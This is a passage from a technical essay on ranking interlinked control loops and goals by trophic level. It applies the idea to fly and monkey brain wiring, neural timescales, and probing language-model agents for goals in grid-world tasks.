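Here the sum covers the other nodes m, uₙ is the total weight of the arrows entering and leaving node n, and vₙ is the weight entering minus the weight leaving. Only differences between levels matter, so we can set one level to zero. In a control graph, arrows run from end to means, so a lower level would indicate a goal closer to the ultimate end.

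MacKay and colleagues prove that the minimum value of F, called the trophic incoherence, lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 if every arrow climbs exactly one level. It is 1 if all connected nodes have the same level, which happens exactly when every node has as much weight entering as leaving.

In the six-loop network, with every arrow weighted equally, loop 1 has level 0, loops 2, 3, 4 and 6 have level 1, and loop 5 has level 2. Loop 2 has arrows from loops 1 and 4 and an arrow to loop 3, so the left side of its equation is 3 × 1 − (0 + 1 + 1) = 1, which matches the right side, 2 − 1 = 1. The three arrows outside the cycle fit exactly, while each of the three inside it differs from its target by 1, so F = 3/6 = 0.5.

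The loops in the cycle stay tied because giving them equal levels minimizes the average squared error of the cycle's arrows. Going once round the cycle returns to the starting level, so the climbs along its arrows add up to zero. The average squared error is then 1 plus the average squared climb, which is smallest when every climb is zero. The loops can therefore get different levels only if arrows outside the cycle affect their levels or the arrows have different weights.

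The table shows what happens when we add one arrow to the plain cycle or to the six-loop network.

| Network | Arrows whose removal alone breaks every cycle | Levels of loops 2, 3 and 4 | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cycle 2→3→4→2 alone | any of the three | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| The same cycle with 2→4 added | 4→2 | 0, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.9 |
| The six-loop network | any of the three in the cycle | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 |
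| The six-loop network with 1→5 added | any of the three in the cycle | 0.73, 0.55, 0.64 | 0.47 |

Adding 2→4 to the plain cycle makes both methods put loop 2 first and loop 4 last. But the incoherence is 0.9, so the level rises by only 0.1 along the average arrow, and the ranking explains little of the wiring. Loop 2 still serves loop 4 through the arrow 4→2.

The last row is more worrying. Loop 1 already ranked above loop 5, so adding the arrow 1→5 doesn't change the partial order. The arrow doesn't touch the cycle, and loop 5 sets no other loop's reference, so the arrow can't affect any reference in the cycle. Yet it breaks the tie, putting loop 3 above loop 4 and loop 4 above loop 2. The levels have to be consistent across the whole diagram, so an arrow can change the levels of loops it doesn't influence. F also falls slightly, which would suggest a better ranking.

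A low F does not mean that a network has few cycles, either. In *Directed Cycles as Higher-Order Units of Information Processing in Complex Networks*, Rajpal, Expert and Vasiliauskaitė (2025) added single cycles to random networks. F rose clearly in small networks but hardly changed in large ones, so they also calculated a separate score from the cycle's own arrows. F can also be above 0 without any cycle. With the arrows 1→2, 2→3 and 1→3, F is 1/9, because loop 3 can't be both one and two levels above loop 1.

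Levels can be useful even when every node is in one component. MacKay and colleagues ranked 35 industries in 57 economies by the value of what they bought from one another. Nearly everywhere, energy extraction and finance were near the supplying end, and education and public administration near the buying end. The arrows are all measured in dollars, and the ranking only describes which way most of the money and goods flow.

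Control loops often have no such common unit, and their trophic levels then depend on the units we choose. With the original weights of 0.8 and 0.1, loop A comes 0.78 levels before loop B. If we change the units so that the two weights swap, B comes 0.78 levels before A, and F is still 0.40.

### Maps of the fly brain

Condensation orders very little of a fruit fly larva's brain. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) uses a map of the whole brain, with 3,013 neurons and 111,243 connections. A single component contains 2,825 of the neurons. Another 80 send signals into it without receiving any back, and 97 receive signals from it without sending any back. About 88% of neuron pairs are inside the large component, so condensation leaves them unranked.

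For the adult fly, FlyWire's *Feedforward Sort with Minimum Feedback* invited the public to find the best order for the neurons in a map with 41.9 million synapses, the contacts through which neurons pass signals. A standard method produced an order in which 69% of the synapses point forward, from an earlier neuron to a later one. The winning entry in October 2024 reached 85%, and later entries improved on it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. About 6.4 million synapses still point backward.

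The 85% figure is hard to judge by itself. Reversing an order turns every backward synapse into a forward one and vice versa, so either the order or its reverse puts at least half of them forward. A better baseline than half would be the share that the best order puts forward in a fly brain with randomised synapse directions, like the comparison Zhao and Zhou made for the worm.

A bigger problem for ranking goals is that the "forward" connections may be the wrong ones to keep. *Feedforward Ordering in Neural Connectomes via Feedback Arc Minimization* (2025) describes the aim as separating feedback from the flow that runs from lower to higher levels of processing. In Powers's theory, signals carrying what an animal senses travel up, while reference signals travel down. If Powers was right, an order based on the upward connections discards the reference signals, which are the arrows that belong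 in the control graph.

The discarded feedback connections may also make up the larger part of the wiring. *The Connectome and the Quest for the Functional Logic* (2026) describes the fly's early olfactory system as "a thin feedforward backbone wrapped in a much heavier layer of feedback" and argues that any explanation of how the system works should begin with the feedback.

### The visual cortex

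The best-known attempt to order part of a brain used the cortical layers where connections start and end, as well as which areas they link. In 1991, Felleman and Van Essen ranked 32 areas of the macaque monkey's cortex, 25 of them mainly visual. Connected areas generally send signals both ways, so direction alone can't rank them, but the two directions use different layers. "Forward" connections start mostly in the upper layers and end in layer 4, while "backward" connections start mostly in the deep layers and end outside layer 4 (Hilgetag and Goulas, 2020, *‘Hierarchy’ in the organization of brain networks*). Felleman and Van Essen arranged the areas so that as many forward connections as possible pointed up and as many backward ones as possible pointed down.

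*Optimization of cortical hierarchies with continuous scales and ranges*, by Reid, Krumnack and colleagues, reports that the 1991 scheme covered 318 of the 992 possible relations between areas and violated the rule eight times. Hilgetag, O'Neill and Young (1996), in *Indeterminate organization of the visual system*, then searched for better schemes by computer and found at least 150,000 with only six violations each. Only limited computing power kept them from finding more. V1 and V2, where visual signals first reach the cortex, stayed at the bottom in all of these schemes, but the positions of many higher areas varied widely between them.

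These results are compatible. Only six of more than 300 relations are violations, so the layers show a consistent direction. But more than one list of areas can fit that direction, just as several lists fitted the arrows of the six-loop network.

Reid and colleagues tried to reduce the ambiguity by letting levels be any number and letting each connection span a range of distances. Across ten versions of these ranges, V1 was always at the bottom and an area at the front of the temporal lobe at the top. The areas in between moved only a little, although Reid and colleagues note that the best order may still not be unique.

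They also tested whether the share of a connection's neurons that lie in the upper layers, a measure from earlier work, directly gives the distance between levels. The fitted distances differed greatly from these shares, especially near the top. They suspect that the shares are comparable only within a single experiment, which would leave the distances without a common unit.

Even a reliable anatomical order need not match how the areas work. Hilgetag and Goulas point out that areas on different levels of the scheme often respond to an image at nearly the same time. The minimum number of connections from the eye to an area predicts its response time much better than its level does, but gives a different, flatter order. *Combining Structural Connectivity and Response Latencies* suggests another order based on both wiring and timing, and concedes that there may be no single order that explains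 every kind of data.

The visual areas of mice have a looser order. *Hierarchical and nonhierarchical features of the mouse visual cortical network* studied the layers in which connections from ten visual areas ended. The connections between pairs of areas fitted a hierarchy, but its levels overlapped, and some circuits inside it were not hierarchical.

The layer patterns are the brain evidence most relevant to reference-setting, because they separate upward connections from downward ones. If downward connections set references, the layers would show which arrows to put in the control graph. But a downward connection might instead change how strongly an area responds, as attention does, without setting a reference. We can't tell from anatomy alone which of these a connection does.

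### Timescales, tasks and seizures

Neuroscientists also rank brain regions by intrinsic timescale, which is how long a region's activity stays similar to its recent past. *Distinct hierarchical alterations of intrinsic neural timescales*, a study of psychosis, compared timescales in 100 healthy young people with two structural measures used to rank regions, including cortical thickness. The researchers found no systematic relation across the whole brain. The measures agreed better within the auditory, visual and touch systems, so the researchers used only those systems. Even perfect agreement would not show that slow regions set the goals of fast ones, because a slow loop can serve a fast one.

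The order of brain regions can also change while the anatomy stays the same. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Asllani and colleagues (2024), in *Broken detailed balance and entropy production in directed networks*, used brain scans to estimate how strongly each region's activity predicted that of the others, then calculated trophic levels. The hierarchy changed when people performed tasks. An arrow in such a network represents a statistical influence, which could carry a reference, a sensed value or neither.

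Kissack, Drysdale and Johnson (2026), in *Trophic structure predicts seizure propagation in brain network models*, tested whether trophic incoherence (F) predicts how easily seizures spread. They simulated 2,000 networks of 128 nodes and 10,000 networks of 20 nodes, with two kinds of coupling between nodes. The rank correlation between F and the amount of seizure activity ranged from 0.81 to 0.97, where 1 means a perfect match in order.

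These networks were artificial, and their arrows carried activity rather than goals. F also correlated at about 0.95 with the size of the largest component, so the effect of trophic levels is hard to separate from the effect of having many nodes that lie on cycles. The result is consistent with our finding that references can grow without limit when cycles are strong enough, but it isn't evidence of any order among the nodes of a cycle.

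### Where a trained network can hold a cycle

Most language models are transformers, which compute each piece of output in a series of layers. Each layer uses results only from earlier layers, so a single forward pass contains no cycles. A pass can calculate how far something is from a target, but it cannot act, sense the result and act again. Even one control loop therefore has to span several passes, through the text that the model generates, a memory it can write to, or its environment.

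Suppose a language-model agent manages a software release and keeps two targets in its notes: the number of days until release, D, and the number of features to include, N. Whenever it updates the notes, it moves the date to allow for the features and adjusts the features to fit the date:

D = 6 + 2N

N = 5 + 0.25D

The 6 days are for final testing, and a contract requires the 5 features. The targets settle at 32 days and 13 features. Both targets persist from one update to the next, and each helps set the other, so they belong to the same component. This holds even though each pass runs in one direction only and a diagram unrolled in time has no cycle.

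Unlike transformers, recurrent networks feed their own activity back into themselves, so they can hold a cycle of control loops internally, without passing it through their output. To find out where a cycle runs, we could hold the network's inputs constant and prevent it from reading its own earlier output. This would stop a cycle that runs through the output, but one inside a recurrent network could continue.

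### Looking for goals inside trained networks

To draw a control graph for a trained network, we would first have to find its goals. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this is possible (*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, 2025). They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers, called probes, to identify a network's task from its weights. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that "Goals are not directly encoded", because networks with many different sets of weights can pursue the same goal. They also argue that a goal depends partly on the environment. For example, a mouse that looks for something yellow may be looking for cheese without representing cheese.

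The experiment used only tiny networks, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure could be due to the kinds of probe they used. A network's weights also may not contain all of its goals. A thermostat's setting can't be read from its wiring. Likewise, a goal that a user gives a language model in a prompt affects the model's activations, the temporary values it calculates while running, but not its weights.

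Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked instead at the activations of the language model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grids of 7 to 15 squares a side towards a goal square. In one version, the agent had to fetch a key to get through a locked door that blocked the way, and it succeeded every time.

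A second version kept the key but had no door, so the key was useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. A third version had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The agent collected the key in 67% of runs, although we would expect about 50% if it had no preference between the routes.

Removing the door resembles the cutting test, because reaching the goal square no longer gives the agent a reason to want the key. Any remaining pull toward the key would reflect a separate standard for getting it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that this pull may come from training text in which keys usually mean progress in a game, though there are other possible explanations. The experiment shows that wanting to reach the goal can lead the agent to fetch a key, but it did not test whether wanting the key can change where the agent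 wants to go.

Arghal and colleagues then used probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The best probes identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually located the goal to within two squares. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid. About 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid made sense on the reconstructed one, which suggests that the agent often had an inaccurate map rather than a different goal.

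Reading a goal's location from the activations doesn't show that the model uses it. Arghal and colleagues also replaced parts of the activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the positions they had probed had no effect. The agent's choices changed only when they replaced all the layers at once, either at the part of the prompt that described the grid or just before the model gave its move. They leave open how the activations cause the behaviour.

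### How to map which goal sets which

Neither study measured whether one learned goal sets the reference of another, so neither gives us an arrow for a control graph. To find one, we would have to change the goals and watch what follows:

1. Find a candidate reference signal and change it. The system should start to bring about a different result, and should correct disturbances that move it away from that result. In the grid world, changing the stored goal location should send the agent to a new square, and it should return there if we move it away.
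2. Keep everything the system senses the same, change the first reference again, and measure the second. Otherwise the second reference might change only because the environment did.
3. Change the second reference and measure the first.
4. Make unrelated changes of the same size, to check that the effect isn't just a result of disturbing the network.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe a test from animal research that can help with the first step. A rat learns to find water in a maze, and the experimenters then move the water. If the rat stops going to the old place after only a little training, this suggests that it was pursuing a goal and not following a habit. An agent that kept fetching a key after learning that the door was gone would fail a similar test, and we might then have no goal to put in the graph.

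In the release example, we could carry out the second and third steps by editing the notes. If we change the date and the agent revises the number of features it plans, while the finished work stays the same, there is an arrow from the date to the features. If we instead tell the agent that more features are finished and it brings the date forward, we have changed what it senses, so we can't infer an arrow between the targets from this result.

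We can also measure the coupling weights without editing either target directly. If the contract requires one more feature, the targets settle at 15 features and 36 days. The feature target has risen by 2 and the date by 4, so the weight from features to date is 4/2 = 2. If final testing takes one day longer, the targets settle at 34 days and 13.5 features, and the weight from date to features is 0.5/2 = 0.25. With more than two goals, we would have to solve linear equations, because a change in one goal can reach another through a third.

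This works only if we know each goal's own standard and can change it separately, which is easy with the agent's notes but not with a language model's activations. Finding no effect would also be weak evidence against an arrow, because Arghal and colleagues found that changing one layer did nothing, even where a probe could read the goal's location.
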